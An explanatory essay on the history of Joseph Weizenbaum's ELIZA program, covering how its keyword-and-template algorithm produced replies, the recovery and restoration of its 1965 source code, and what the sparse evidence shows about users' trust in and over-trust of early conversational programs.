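# ELIZA and early conversational teaching programs: what they showed about users' trust in machines

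## ELIZA, Weizenbaum and the meanings of trust

ELIZA is a computer program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966. A person typed a sentence in ordinary English, and the program built a reply by matching patterns of words. It took all its lines from a separate file, the script, which held the keywords and rules for one subject or role. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turned a patient's statements into questions. It answered "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" with "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE."

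Many histories call ELIZA the first chatbot, and writers on artificial intelligence often cite it as proof that people trust machines too readily. Whether it proves that depends on what its users did and on what "trust" means, and writers on ELIZA have used the word in several different senses.

Weizenbaum (1923–2008) worked as an industrial programmer before he became a professor. He fled Nazi Germany with his family as a teenager, served in the US Army as a meteorologist, and in the 1950s worked at General Electric on a system that automated the processing of bank checks, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. In 1962, still at General Electric, he published a two-page article on a simple strategy for the board game gomoku, titled "How to make a computer *appear* intelligent" (his emphasis). Shrager (2024), in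 *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, reads the article as an early sign that Weizenbaum cared less about what such programs do than about how people interpret them. MIT took him on as a visiting professor in 1963. In 1976, ten years after ELIZA, he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which made him one of the best-known critics of his own field and is the source of some of the most quoted remarks about ELIZA's users.

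### A typewriter wired to a shared computer

Project MAC, an MIT research program with money from the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, paid for part of the work. It ran a time-sharing system, which let many people use one large computer at once. The science writer James Gleick recalls in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* that computers then had no screens and that scientists mainly communicated with them through punched cards. A researcher typically handed over a deck of cards and came back later for a printout. A MAC user instead typed messages on a typewriter that also printed the answers and could be a long way from the computer. Weizenbaum wrote in *ELIZA* (1966) that this user had the illusion of being alone on the computer.

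Users ended a message by pressing the carriage return twice, then waited for a reply, which came out in capitals. The wait depended partly on how many other people were on the system. Users could not type a question mark, because the system treated it as a command to delete the line.

Few people in 1966 had used a computer, and fewer still had typed plain English to one and received a reply in English. Early users were enthralled by ELIZA, surely in part because this was new to them. Weizenbaum's paper contains no comparison that could separate the effect of novelty from the effect of the conversation itself.

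Educators had their own reasons for wanting a machine that could converse. In the 1960s, teaching by a program that presented material, asked questions and reacted to answers was called computer-assisted instruction. It let each student work at his or her own pace and get an immediate response, which one teacher with thirty pupils cannot offer. But a typical lesson program compared what the student typed with a list of answers its author had foreseen. It could mark "9.8" right and "12" wrong, but it could do very little with a remark like "I don't see why the heavier ball doesn't land first", which would help a human tutor find out what the student had misunderstood. A program that accepted sentences in the student's own words looked like a way around this problem.

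ELIZA accepted users' sentences, but that didn't mean it understood them. Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding, "as every teacher should know", is whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what he hears. ELIZA discarded nearly everything users typed. A small group at MIT still adapted it for teaching, and Shrager says education was the main use MIT explored for it.

Weizenbaum named ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, the working-class woman in George Bernard Shaw's 1913 play *Pygmalion* whom a professor of phonetics trains to pass as a member of high society. He chose the name because users could keep improving the program's language, as a "teacher" would. They had to do this by editing the script, since ELIZA did not learn from its conversations. The person therefore taught the machine, the reverse of computer-assisted instruction. Weizenbaum added that his ELIZA,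 like Shaw's, could be made to "appear even more civilized", but he left the relation between appearance and reality to the playwright.

### What the 1966 paper contains

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on ELIZA describes a program and has no sample, control group or measure of trust. Most of it deals with technical problems, such as how to find the most important keyword in a sentence and what to print when a sentence contains no keyword. It includes one long example conversation, but this is not a raw record. Berry and Ciston (2024) found other versions in the MIT archives, some edited by hand. In one from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, rather than her mother as in the published version.

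Weizenbaum wrote only one sentence about what he had observed of users' beliefs, saying that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He called these people "subjects" but described no experiment. He did not report how many there were, out of how many in total, what they had been told beforehand, or what finally changed their minds.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum sketched possible experiments. An experimenter could lead people to believe that a human was typing from another room, then make the program's replies systematically worse to find when they stopped believing it. Or the experimenter could tell people at the outset that they were talking with a machine and see what they came to believe about it from the conversation. Shrager reports that Weizenbaum also outlined a companion paper on such experiments. As far as anyone knows, the paper never got past a draft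 and he never ran the experiments.

In the gomoku article, Weizenbaum had jokingly proposed scoring an "artificially intelligent" program by the percentage of observers it fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on. A program that fooled six out of ten people for five minutes each would score 0.6 × 5 = 3. The ELIZA paper gives neither the percentage of observers fooled nor the time they took to catch on.

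Accounts of Weizenbaum's aim differ. Smithsonian magazine says that he wanted to demonstrate technical capacity and had no plan to show how people react. Shrager argues that ELIZA was a platform for research on how people interpret machines, and that DOCTOR was only the demonstration. The paper's full title supports Shrager, since it calls ELIZA a program "For the Study of" communication between man and machine. So does the outline, which opens with how people wrongly feel understood. Shrager presents this as a hypothesis. If he is right, Weizenbaum built ELIZA for an experiment that he did not carry out.

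### Five things called trust

When people say that users trusted ELIZA, they may mean that users took the program for a person. People make a similar mistake when they answer the phone, say hello, and need a few seconds to notice that the voice is a recording. Weizenbaum's stubborn subjects took ELIZA for a person, if his one sentence about them is accurate. Because this is a factual belief about who is at the other end, it is fairly easy to test.

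Crediting the program with understanding is different, because a person can do it while knowing that it is only software. For example, a customer might type into a shop's automated help window that the missing parcel was a birthday present for her son. She knows she is writing to software, but she expects it to understand why the parcel matters.

Trust can also mean confiding. People type a medical worry into a search engine before they mention it to their husband or wife, without necessarily thinking that the search engine understands them. Some may find it easier to be candid because nobody is there. A famous example is Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she used DOCTOR. She knew it was a program, so her request is not evidence that she took it for a person.

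Reliance means acting on a system's output, or accepting it without checking. A traveler relies on an app when he reads a platform number from it and walks there without looking at the departures board, whether or not he would tell the app a secret.

Finally, a person can let a machine decide what happens next. Someone learning Spanish opens an app, does whatever lesson comes up, and stops when the app marks the day complete. She may do this even if she doubts individual answers. Weizenbaum's later warnings were largely about handing over decisions in this way. In 1976 he wrote that people ought not to give computers "tasks that demand wisdom", a line quoted in Smithsonian magazine.

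DOCTOR provides little evidence about some meanings of trust. It asserted almost nothing and imitated Rogerian psychotherapy, in which the client leads and the therapist follows, so users had hardly anything to rely on. Stories about DOCTOR can show people mistaking it for a human, crediting it with understanding or confiding in it, but they are little evidence of whether anyone would have accepted a wrong answer from it. A teaching program states facts, marks answers and often picks the next question, so it can show whether users rely on what a machine tells them.

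Sociologists also use "trust" in a technical sense. Harold Garfinkel, who studied how people make sense of one another in ordinary talk, worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968. He used the term "trust conditions" for what people must take for granted to interact at all, which is that the other party follows the same rules and is competent until they show otherwise. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Down*, apply the idea to his ELIZA work. This kind of trust comes before any judgment of the machine. Someone who types a second line to ELIZA and tries to make sense of the reply may already trust it in this sense, without having decided that the program is intelligent or reliable.

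### Over-trust

Over-trust means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. A claim of over-trust therefore needs evidence of both how much people rely on the system and how often it is right. Suppose a tutoring program solves nine out of ten physics problems correctly, and a student copies all ten answers, including the wrong one. Accepting that error may be sensible in ungraded practice, given how long checking would take, but it would be reckless when calculating a drug dose. A student who rejected all ten answers would be trusting the program too little, while one who accepts every result from a working pocket calculator is not over-trusting it.

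This arithmetic does not work for DOCTOR, because a reply such as TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY is neither right nor wrong. There is therefore no error rate to compare with users' behavior.

Weizenbaum came close to discussing trust in his 1966 paper on ELIZA. He observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever was responsible had to keep judging how far to believe it. He wrote that ELIZA showed how easily a program can create an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility", and he saw a danger in this. Accepting a program's replies is a large step beyond thinking that it understands what one says. Users may plausibly take that step, but the paper has no evidence on whether they do.

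### The ELIZA effect and its name

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to credit a conversational program with more understanding than it has. Berry and Ciston quote the two most frequently cited descriptions, both from the 1990s. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words that a computer has strung together. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described a general tendency "to treat responsive computer programs as more intelligent than they really are". She attributed this to the way very small amounts of interactivity make us "project our own complexity onto the undeserving object".

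The two versions are similar but not identical. Hofstadter's concerns what people read into text, while Turkle's concerns how they treat a program, and people can treat something as intelligent without believing that it is.

Neither version is about reliance. A driver who feels that the navigation system is annoyed with him, and then takes the correct exit, shows something like the ELIZA effect without over-trusting the system. An accountant who copies a total from a spreadsheet with a broken formula has over-trusted it, probably without ever thinking that it understands her.

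Hofstadter's phrase "than is warranted" also makes the effect a mistake by definition, and not everyone accepts that description of ELIZA's users. According to Garfinkel's explanation, as reconstructed by Eisenmann and colleagues, the conversations felt human because users did the work of conversation for both sides, with the same skills they would use to talk with a person. On that account, someone can build on ELIZA's replies, and even enjoy them, without believing anything false about the program. A transcript alone often does not show whether a user was mistaken about the program.

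Popular use has broadened the term further. Smithsonian magazine applies it to projecting any human quality onto a machine. In 2026, Gleick applied it to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had come to think that Anthropic's chatbot Claude was conscious. A belief that a machine has experiences goes beyond both 1990s definitions.

Who coined the name "Eliza effect" is unclear. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* says Weizenbaum called it that, but cites no source. Berry and Ciston, who have worked through his papers, say the name came later. Ciston (2026), in *The First Chatbot's Multiple Personalities*, writes only that the fallacy was "soon known" by that name. In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum called it "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

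The first use of the term "ELIZA effect" remains untraced. It was circulating in online forums by 1991 and is probably older. Some popular histories credit Turkle with coining it, but this seems unlikely because Hofstadter, writing in 1995, already treated the term as in common use and complained of "mountains of prose" on the subject. He listed Weizenbaum's 1976 book among that prose, which might be how the attribution to Weizenbaum started, though a book can discuss a phenomenon without using its later name.

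## How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

ELIZA did very little with a sentence, which limits how much understanding people could reasonably credit it with. Anyone with a copy of the DOCTOR script can work out most of its replies by hand. Even its greeting, HOW DO YOU DO. PLEASE TELL ME YOUR PROBLEM, was a line in the script. Weizenbaum printed the full script at the end of his 1966 paper, where it takes up less than two pages.

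### Choosing a keyword

ELIZA read the user's text from left to right and looked up each word in the script's list of keywords. As it went, it changed "I" and "me" to "you", "my" to "your", "you" to "I", and "am" to "are", so that a statement the user made about herself came out addressed to her.

ELIZA swapped pronouns without regard to grammar, so "you" became "I" even where English needs "me". In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe adding a rule for greetings to a restored copy of the program. When they typed "hi there you fun program you", it printed HELLO FROM THERE I FUN PROGRAM I.

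A sentence often contains several keywords, so the script could give each one a rank. In Weizenbaum's example, "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Without ranks, ELIZA would have used "I" because it comes first, and produced something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a specific person or event in mind, so he ranked "everybody" above "I". ELIZA could then reply with a question about who in particular the user was thinking of.

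"Computer" and "machine" had the highest rank in DOCTOR, 50, so if a user mentioned her mother and a computer in the same phrase, ELIZA replied with a question about the computer (DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU).

ELIZA saved the lower-ranked keywords, and a rule could make it drop one keyword and try the next. But it worked on only one phrase of the input. If it had found a keyword by the time it reached a comma or a period, it discarded everything after the punctuation mark. Otherwise, it discarded everything before the mark and kept scanning. It therefore dropped "Well" from "Well, my boyfriend made me come here". It kept only the first four words of "I need some help, that much seems certain" and replied WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT SOME HELP.

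### "You are very helpful"

Weizenbaum traced the sentence "You are very helpful" through the whole procedure. During the scan, ELIZA replaced the keyword "you" with "I", producing the ungrammatical text "I are very helpful".

Each keyword came with a list of decomposition rules, the patterns that split a sentence into numbered parts. In these patterns a 0 stands for any number of words, including none. ELIZA tried the rules in the order in which the script listed them. For "you", it began with

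(0 I REMIND YOU OF 0)

which failed, since the sentence contains no "remind". It went on to

(0 I ARE 0)

which fit, and split the sentence into four parts:

| Part | Element of the pattern | Words it matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (none) |
| 2 | I | I |
| 3 | ARE | are |
| 4 | 0 | very helpful |

Attached to this decomposition rule was a list of reassembly rules, the templates for building replies. ELIZA took the one at the top:

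(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4)

ELIZA put part 4 in place of the number and printed WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM VERY HELPFUL. The template's fixed words "I AM" corrected the grammar that the swap had broken. ELIZA never used the meaning of "very helpful" and would have put "a retired plumber" in the same slot.

If (0 I ARE 0) had also failed, ELIZA would have tried looser patterns. The last one for "you" is (0 I 0), which matches any sentence containing the keyword. A script writer had to put such a pattern last, because ELIZA would never try any pattern listed after it.

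ELIZA also recorded which reassembly rule it had used. Each time (0 I ARE 0) fit another sentence, it used the next rule in the list: DOES IT PLEASE YOU TO BELIEVE I AM 4, then DO YOU SOMETIMES WISH YOU WERE 4, then PERHAPS YOU WOULD LIKE TO BE 4, before returning to the first. A user who typed the same sentence twice in a row would get two different answers.

The conversation that Weizenbaum published shows this rotation. DOCTOR has four reassembly rules for a phrase in which "my" comes before a word for a relative. Four times in the conversation, "my" is the top keyword and a word for a parent follows it. ELIZA replied TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY, then WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU, then YOUR FATHER, and some turns later WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR FATHER. ELIZA was applying the four rules in the order in which Weizenbaum typed them, though the replies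 read like those of a therapist closing in on the important parent. A fifth such sentence would have brought back TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY.

ELIZA recognized relatives only because the script attached the label "family" to certain words. The list has "wife" but not "husband".

Keywords could also share rules, which saved space. DOCTOR uses the rules for "what" to answer "how" and "when", and one of the possible replies for "am" is a similar link. According to Weizenbaum, a user who typed "Am I sick" might get DO YOU BELIEVE YOU ARE SICK or WHY DO YOU ASK, depending on how often that pattern had already come up. A user could easily have mistaken this variation for tact.

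### "Bullies." and the return of the boyfriend

Many things people type contain no keyword. DOCTOR has four stock remarks for these inputs, including PLEASE GO ON and I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY. All four make sense after almost any sentence.

ELIZA also had a more impressive way to handle input without a keyword. Whenever "my" was the top keyword in a sentence, ELIZA built a spare reply from that sentence in addition to the one it printed, and added the spare to the end of a queue. DOCTOR has four templates for these spares, such as EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR 3. If a later input had no keyword, ELIZA could print a spare from the queue and seem to remember something the user had said.

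When an input had no keyword, ELIZA sometimes printed a reply it had saved in a queue earlier in the conversation. Weizenbaum wrote only that "a certain counting mechanism" had to be in a particular state for this to happen. For more than fifty years nobody outside his circle could tell what that meant, until the program's source code turned up. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, identified the mechanism as a variable called LIMIT, which cycles from 1 to 4. If LIMIT was 4 and the queue was not empty when an input without a keyword arrived, ELIZA printed the oldest saved reply and deleted it from the queue. Otherwise it answered such an input with a stock remark.

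This explains the ending of the published conversation, which is probably its cleverest moment. The user has said that her father is afraid of everybody. ELIZA asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of him, and she types "Bullies." ELIZA then asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. She had not referred to her boyfriend for ten turns, so the reply looks as though a therapist has noticed a pattern in how men treat her.

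The counter and the queue are enough to produce this line. The user's third input was "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA answered it and stored a spare reply made of the fixed words DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR and the rest of her sentence. Four of her later sentences, all about her parents, also had "my" as the top keyword, so by the end five spares were waiting and the one about her boyfriend was the oldest. In Weizenbaum's code the counter starts at 1 and moves on by one with each input, so it was at 4 on the third, seventh, eleventh and fifteenth inputs. "Bullies." was the fifteenth and contains no keyword, so ELIZA used the oldest spare. If the user had typed it one turn earlier or later, she would have received a stock remark.

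This line raised some suspicion for a while. Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that it uses the last of the script's four memory templates, although it was the first memory ELIZA brought back. In a 2020 email on ELIZAGEN, a website about the program's history, he took this as evidence that Weizenbaum had "cheated" to make the dialogue more impressive. Anthony Hay, a programmer who had rebuilt ELIZA in C++ from the published description, replied that Weizenbaum's paper calls the choice of template random, so the last one could have come up by chance.

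Hay explains in *A Certain Counting Mechanism* that the code chose a template using a hash of the last word in the user's text, rather than in order or at random. A hash is a fixed calculation that turns a word into a number, so the same last word always led to the same template. In the boyfriend sentence that word was "here". When Lane and colleagues ran the recovered program with the published script, it printed the boyfriend line exactly as it appears in the paper. Drafts in the archive show that Weizenbaum edited the conversation, but he did not need to alter this reply.

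### What the program had no place for

ELIZA had no model of the subject under discussion. DOCTOR's rule for bad news matches "you are", then any words, then "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". Someone who typed "I am never sick" would read I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE SICK, because the reply leaves out whatever comes between "you are" and the adjective. Similarly, in the published conversation, the user types "He says I'm depressed much of the time", and ELIZA replies I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED. A human therapist might first have asked whether she agreed with him.

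ELIZA also had no model of the user. Weizenbaum imagined a man who says that he is not married and later speaks of his wife. He wrote that a better program should tentatively infer that the man is widowed or divorced, though the man might just be confused. ELIZA could not do this because it kept no facts about the user to compare. Its memory queue held only finished sentences, so it had stored a question about a boyfriend without recording that the user had one.

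ELIZA also had no way to represent whether a statement was true, so it could not treat one statement as evidence against another. If a user typed "I am seven feet tall" and then "I am five feet tall", the published rules would produce the replies IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE SEVEN FEET TALL THAT YOU CAME TO ME and then HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN FIVE FEET TALL.

Weizenbaum thought it slightly unfair to say that the script contained no information about the world. The rule that answers "Everybody hates me" by asking for a particular person is based on his hypothesis about how people exaggerate. But ELIZA could not check whether the hypothesis applied, so it might also answer "Everybody needs water" with CAN YOU THINK OF ANYONE IN PARTICULAR.

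In most conversations, such replies would have exposed the program within a minute. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one side can act as if it knew almost nothing about the world. In a later interview with the writer Pamela McCorduck, which Shrager quotes, he gave the example of a psychiatrist who asks a patient about the fishing fleet in San Francisco. The patient assumes that the psychiatrist wants to hear what he will say, and does not wonder how such an educated man can be ignorant of the fleet.

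DOCTOR's first answer to "What trains go to Boston" is WHY DO YOU ASK. A therapist might well say that, but a railway clerk would have to answer the question. The therapist's role also saved Weizenbaum a great deal of work, because he did not have to store facts about trains, boats or families.

Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA performed best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. People who followed that instruction mostly typed about themselves and their feelings, and the DOCTOR script has many rules for sentences with "I" and "my".

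### The listing in box eight

Weizenbaum published the script and a detailed description of the algorithm, but never the program's code. Researchers who wanted to know exactly how ELIZA behaved had to rely on the description, which is vague in places. In 2021 Shrager and Myles Crowley, an archivist at MIT, went through Weizenbaum's papers looking for the code. They opened the first folder in a box labeled "computer conversations" and found a printout of the code with an early DOCTOR script attached. Weizenbaum's estate agreed to release it to the public.

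The main program is only around 230 lines long and has no explanatory comments, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*. It is also older than the version in Weizenbaum's paper. Hay (2024) dates it to March 1965 and finds that it lacks several features Weizenbaum had added by the time he submitted the paper that September, including the ability to fall back on a lower-ranked keyword.

Hay also compared the two scripts in the printout with the published DOCTOR. The keyword "what" has three possible replies in the earliest script and nine in the next. He thinks Weizenbaum gradually got better at hiding how little the program understood, "almost as if it was built without a plan". With more replies per keyword, users could talk for longer before they saw one repeated, and Weizenbaum could add replies without changing the program.

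To find out whether the code worked, Lane and colleagues restored it on an emulator, a program that makes a modern computer behave like an old one. Theirs reproduced the IBM 7094 that Weizenbaum had used, along with MIT's time-sharing system. Text-recognition software could not read the printout well enough, so the team typed in most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand. Several functions were missing, and the team rewrote them after working out from the surrounding code what they should do. They traced one crash to a single missing zero. On December 21, 2024, the program answered "Men are all alike" with IN WHAT WAY. The team published their account in January 2025.

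The team estimates that 96 percent of the running code is exactly what the archive held. With a corrected copy of the published script, the program reproduced the published conversation except in two places, both of which need features that the early version lacks. The team had to type "I am depressed" instead of "I'm depressed". When they typed that ELIZA was like the user's father in some ways, the program printed "= DIT", a cross-reference from the script that users were not supposed to see.

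While restoring the program, the team also found a bug they had missed when reading the code. A sentence containing a number, such as "you are 999 today", crashes the program. They left the bug in to preserve the program as they had found it.

### What the code corrected

In one of the smaller corrections, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) point out that ELIZA cut sentences at the word "but", which the 1966 paper does not mention, as well as at commas and periods. In the published conversation, the user types "You are not very aggressive", followed by "but" and a second clause about what she thinks ELIZA wants to hide from her. The reply stops at AGGRESSIVE. Without the cut at "but", it would have included the second clause with its pronouns reversed.

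Users of the early version of ELIZA could change the script in the middle of a conversation. If they typed a plus sign, the program printed PLEASE INSTRUCT ME and accepted commands for adding rules, replacing replies and changing ranks. Weizenbaum remarked that a "teacher" could improve the program, and this version did allow it, although he never explained how.

As a test, Lane and colleagues added the keyword "hi" to ELIZA, with GOODBYE as part of the reply. When they typed "hi to all my friends", ELIZA replied YOUR FRIENDS because "my" had a higher rank than "hi". After they raised the rank of "hi", the same sentence produced GOODBYE TO ALL YOUR FRIENDS.

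The code also disproved the common belief that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in Lisp, for decades the favorite programming language of AI researchers. He wrote it in MAD-SLIP, which combined a general-purpose language called MAD with his own functions for handling lists. The mistake came from a Lisp version by Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the consulting company Bolt Beranek and Newman. Cosell read the 1966 paper soon after it appeared, thought he could write something similar, and used Lisp because he wanted to learn it. He worked from the published description and script and never saw the original code.

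Cosell's copy spread much further than the original. His company was building the core of the ARPAnet, the research network that grew into the internet, and his program spread across it to universities that already used Lisp. The MIT computer that ran Weizenbaum's version was never connected to the network. The published script probably added to the confusion, because its many nested parentheses make it look like a Lisp program to anyone skimming the paper.

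ELIZA also spread outside the universities. In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a short version that Shrager had written in 1973 in BASIC, a simple language that came with most early home computers. The program was a couple of pages long, so hobbyists could type it in, and according to Shrager it led to hundreds of further copies.

Someone who remembers talking to ELIZA in the 1970s or later most likely used a copy rather than Weizenbaum's original, and may not know it. In many copies, the DOCTOR script was the whole program, so "ELIZA" came to mean the therapist. These memories are still some evidence of how people react to simple conversational programs, but they are weak evidence of how much Weizenbaum's first users trusted the original.

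Berry and colleagues count at least five major versions of ELIZA at MIT alone between 1965 and 1968 or later. They have also found traces of other scripts, including ARITHM, for tutoring in mathematics, and YAPYAP, for psychiatric research. The later versions could run several scripts at once and pass information between them, and MIT's teachers used an extended version of this kind for their lessons. That version's source code is still missing, though the Berry team suspects that a copy may survive on old backup tapes.

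## Weizenbaum's own explanation of why users believed it

Weizenbaum had the core of his explanation before he wrote ELIZA. In the 1962 gomoku article, published in the trade magazine Datamation, he drew on Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who had suggested in talks that an activity looks intelligent to an observer who cannot understand how it produces its results. Once the observer starts to understand it, he often feels slightly fooled and calls it "merely mechanical" from then on. Two of Weizenbaum's jokes in the article follow from this idea. One is that programs should be scored by how many people they fool, and for how long. The other is that the programs with the highest IQs are those so complex that their own authors have lost track of them.

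Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 proposed testing whether machines could pass for human in typed conversation, had made a similar point in 1948. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes his remark that one man may consider a machine intelligent while another does not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". Gonçalves thinks Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to imitate human intelligence, while Weizenbaum wanted to know how easily people could be misled.

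### The gomoku players

In gomoku, two players take turns marking squares, and the first to get five in a row wins. Weizenbaum's strategy valued each empty square by looking at every line of five squares that ran through it. A line counted for a player only if the opponent had no mark on it. It was worth 5 points with one of the player's marks, 25 with two, 80 with three and 1,000 with four. The program added up these points once for itself and once for its opponent, then chose the square with the highest score:

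score = K₁ × (value to the opponent) + R × K₂ × (value to the program)

K₁ and K₂ are small whole numbers fixed in advance. R is the value of the program's best square divided by the value of the opponent's best square. The program therefore attacked more when its own position was stronger and blocked more when weaker. Weizenbaum had noticed that human players vary their aggressiveness in this way. He thought the program helped create "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity" by building up its own position for a while and only occasionally becoming obviously defensive.

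He also had some evidence about the people who played. After each human move, the program printed the move it would have made in the same position. Novices often chose that same move, and many kept doing so for some time. After many games, a novice would suddenly play differently and begin to win fairly regularly. Weizenbaum gave no figures, but he did describe the players' behavior, which is more than he published about ELIZA's users.

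Weizenbaum admitted that he had never beaten the gomoku program himself, though he knew every rule in it and can hardly have thought it intelligent. Understanding the program made it less impressive but no worse at the game. So someone who understands how a program works, and is no longer impressed by it, may still have good reason to rely on it.

### What users added to the replies

Weizenbaum opened the 1966 paper with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". He wrote that an observer who learns how a program works thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He wanted his readers to reassess ELIZA in this way, and remarked that few programs had ever needed it more. Shrager takes this remark as a sign that Weizenbaum had already seen people talk intimately to the program.

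To explain why such a simple program impressed people, Weizenbaum asked readers to imagine a foreigner with little English who hears "I am very unhappy these days" and understands only "I am". Wishing to seem sympathetic, the foreigner replies, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The foreigner has repeated words he did not understand, but the speaker probably feels listened to.

Users assume that there is a reason behind ELIZA's questions, as a patient would with a psychiatrist's. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption, realistic or not, preserves the user's sense of being heard and understood. The user then credits the program with knowledge, insight and the ability to reason, and interprets its later replies accordingly.

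In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum tested this on his readers. He reprinted the conversation about the boyfriend and told them that if they had found it smooth and natural, they had gone a long way toward verifying his claim. Each of ELIZA's lines except the last responds only to the line just before it, so any other continuity came from the reader. The demonstration is neat, but Weizenbaum had picked the conversation and, as the drafts in the archive show, edited it.

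In both papers he added that users will not defend the illusion "against all odds". They start with generous assumptions and keep their opinion of the other party as long as they can make its replies fit. An odd reply may even raise their opinion, because they think up a more elaborate reason for it. But if the excuses become too many or start to contradict each other, the whole image may collapse, and users decide the other party is not so smart after all.

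If Weizenbaum's explanation is right, users' belief should survive several bad replies and then collapse, rather than weaken a little with each one. But the explanation is hard to test, because a bad reply can either strengthen or weaken belief. Unless it predicts which replies will have which effect, almost any conversation can be made to fit it.

### The experiments he proposed

Some of the experiments planned in the 1966 paper could have settled this, above all the one that would make ELIZA's replies worse until subjects stopped believing that a person was writing them. Weizenbaum hoped to find "predictable thresholds of credibility" and to learn how to write a script that kept up the belief over a long period. He did not specify how he would degrade the replies. An experimenter could replace every tenth reply with a random one for some subjects and every fifth for others, and note when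 each subject first suspected a machine.

Weizenbaum also asked what part the initial instructions played, and it may have been a large one. In the 1967 paper, he reported that people were told before their first conversation with DOCTOR to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were really talking to one, and under no circumstances to leave that role. When they did leave it, DOCTOR's replies quickly got worse. People who follow such instructions will write as if they believed they were talking to a psychiatrist, whatever they actually think. To separate pretense from belief, an experimenter would need a second group that had not been told to pretend.

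Weizenbaum remarks right after these proposals that some subjects, whom he did not count, were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He called this "a striking form of Turing's test" and asked what design would make it more rigorous. Gonçalves rejects the comparison. Turing wanted a machine that learned, and in a 1951 lecture he said that arranging its education to produce a predetermined result would be "a gross form of cheating". ELIZA would not have qualified because Weizenbaum had written its lines in advance.

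None of these experiments would have tested whether people accept a machine's judgment, because DOCTOR gave them hardly anything to accept.

### Understanding for a purpose

By 1967 Weizenbaum no longer treated understanding as something a program either has or lacks. He argued that to be certain another person has understood you, you would have to perceive all of that person's beliefs, which amounts to sharing their entire life experience. Nobody can do this, so people never understand each other completely, and no test of understanding is completely reliable. They still understand each other acceptably well, and what is acceptable depends on the purpose of the conversation. He thought the same standard should apply to machines.

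His example was a conversation with a rewritten ELIZA that could calculate. The user typed some formulas, said that the radius of a ball was 10, and asked for the ball's area. The program asked whether to treat the ball as a circle, and the user said no. It then asked whether to treat the ball as a sphere. The user said yes, and the program printed 1256.6359, very close to the exact answer. When the user later said that a globe was a sphere and a sphere an object, the program worked out the globe's area without asking anything.

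This script could handle geometry but very little else. Weizenbaum noted that "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means" contains five of its keywords, but that the script would only reply that it did not understand. DOCTOR could perhaps have given a suitable answer, but he preferred the admission of failure. DOCTOR kept a conversation going by concealing its misunderstandings, as people sometimes do out of politeness, and he thought a more useful program had to reveal them.

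At the end of the later paper, Weizenbaum wrote that his programs had "understood what they were being told", since they asked relevant questions and solved the problems that users set. In the 1966 paper he had called this understanding an illusion. By the later standard, a user who thinks the geometry script has understood a question about a ball is right. DOCTOR is a harder case, because Weizenbaum did not say whose purpose the understanding has to serve. A user who wants to talk about a quarrel with his father may get all the understanding he needs from TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY, but he gets none if he wants to know whether to apologize.

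### From illusion to delusion

Weizenbaum's tone was much harsher in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The reaction to ELIZA moved him to write the book, according to *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview in MIT's student newspaper. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes his best-known statements from the book. Weizenbaum wrote that he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the computer, and that "extremely short exposures" to a fairly simple program were enough to cause what he called delusional thinking. Berry's article dates the second statement to 1967 in one place, but it does not appear in the 1967 paper.

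In the two papers, Weizenbaum described users as doing what people do in any conversation. He took the same view when he talked to McCorduck for her 1979 history of AI. He told her that people at a cocktail party often give a suitable answer to something they haven't fully understood, and that this is necessary and "not cheating." Shrager agrees that the illusion comes from ordinary interpretation, not an abnormal error. A delusion is normally a belief that someone keeps despite contrary evidence, but the users in Weizenbaum's papers give up their belief as the evidence against it mounts. Strong emotion does not show delusion either, since people cry at films without believing that the actor has died.

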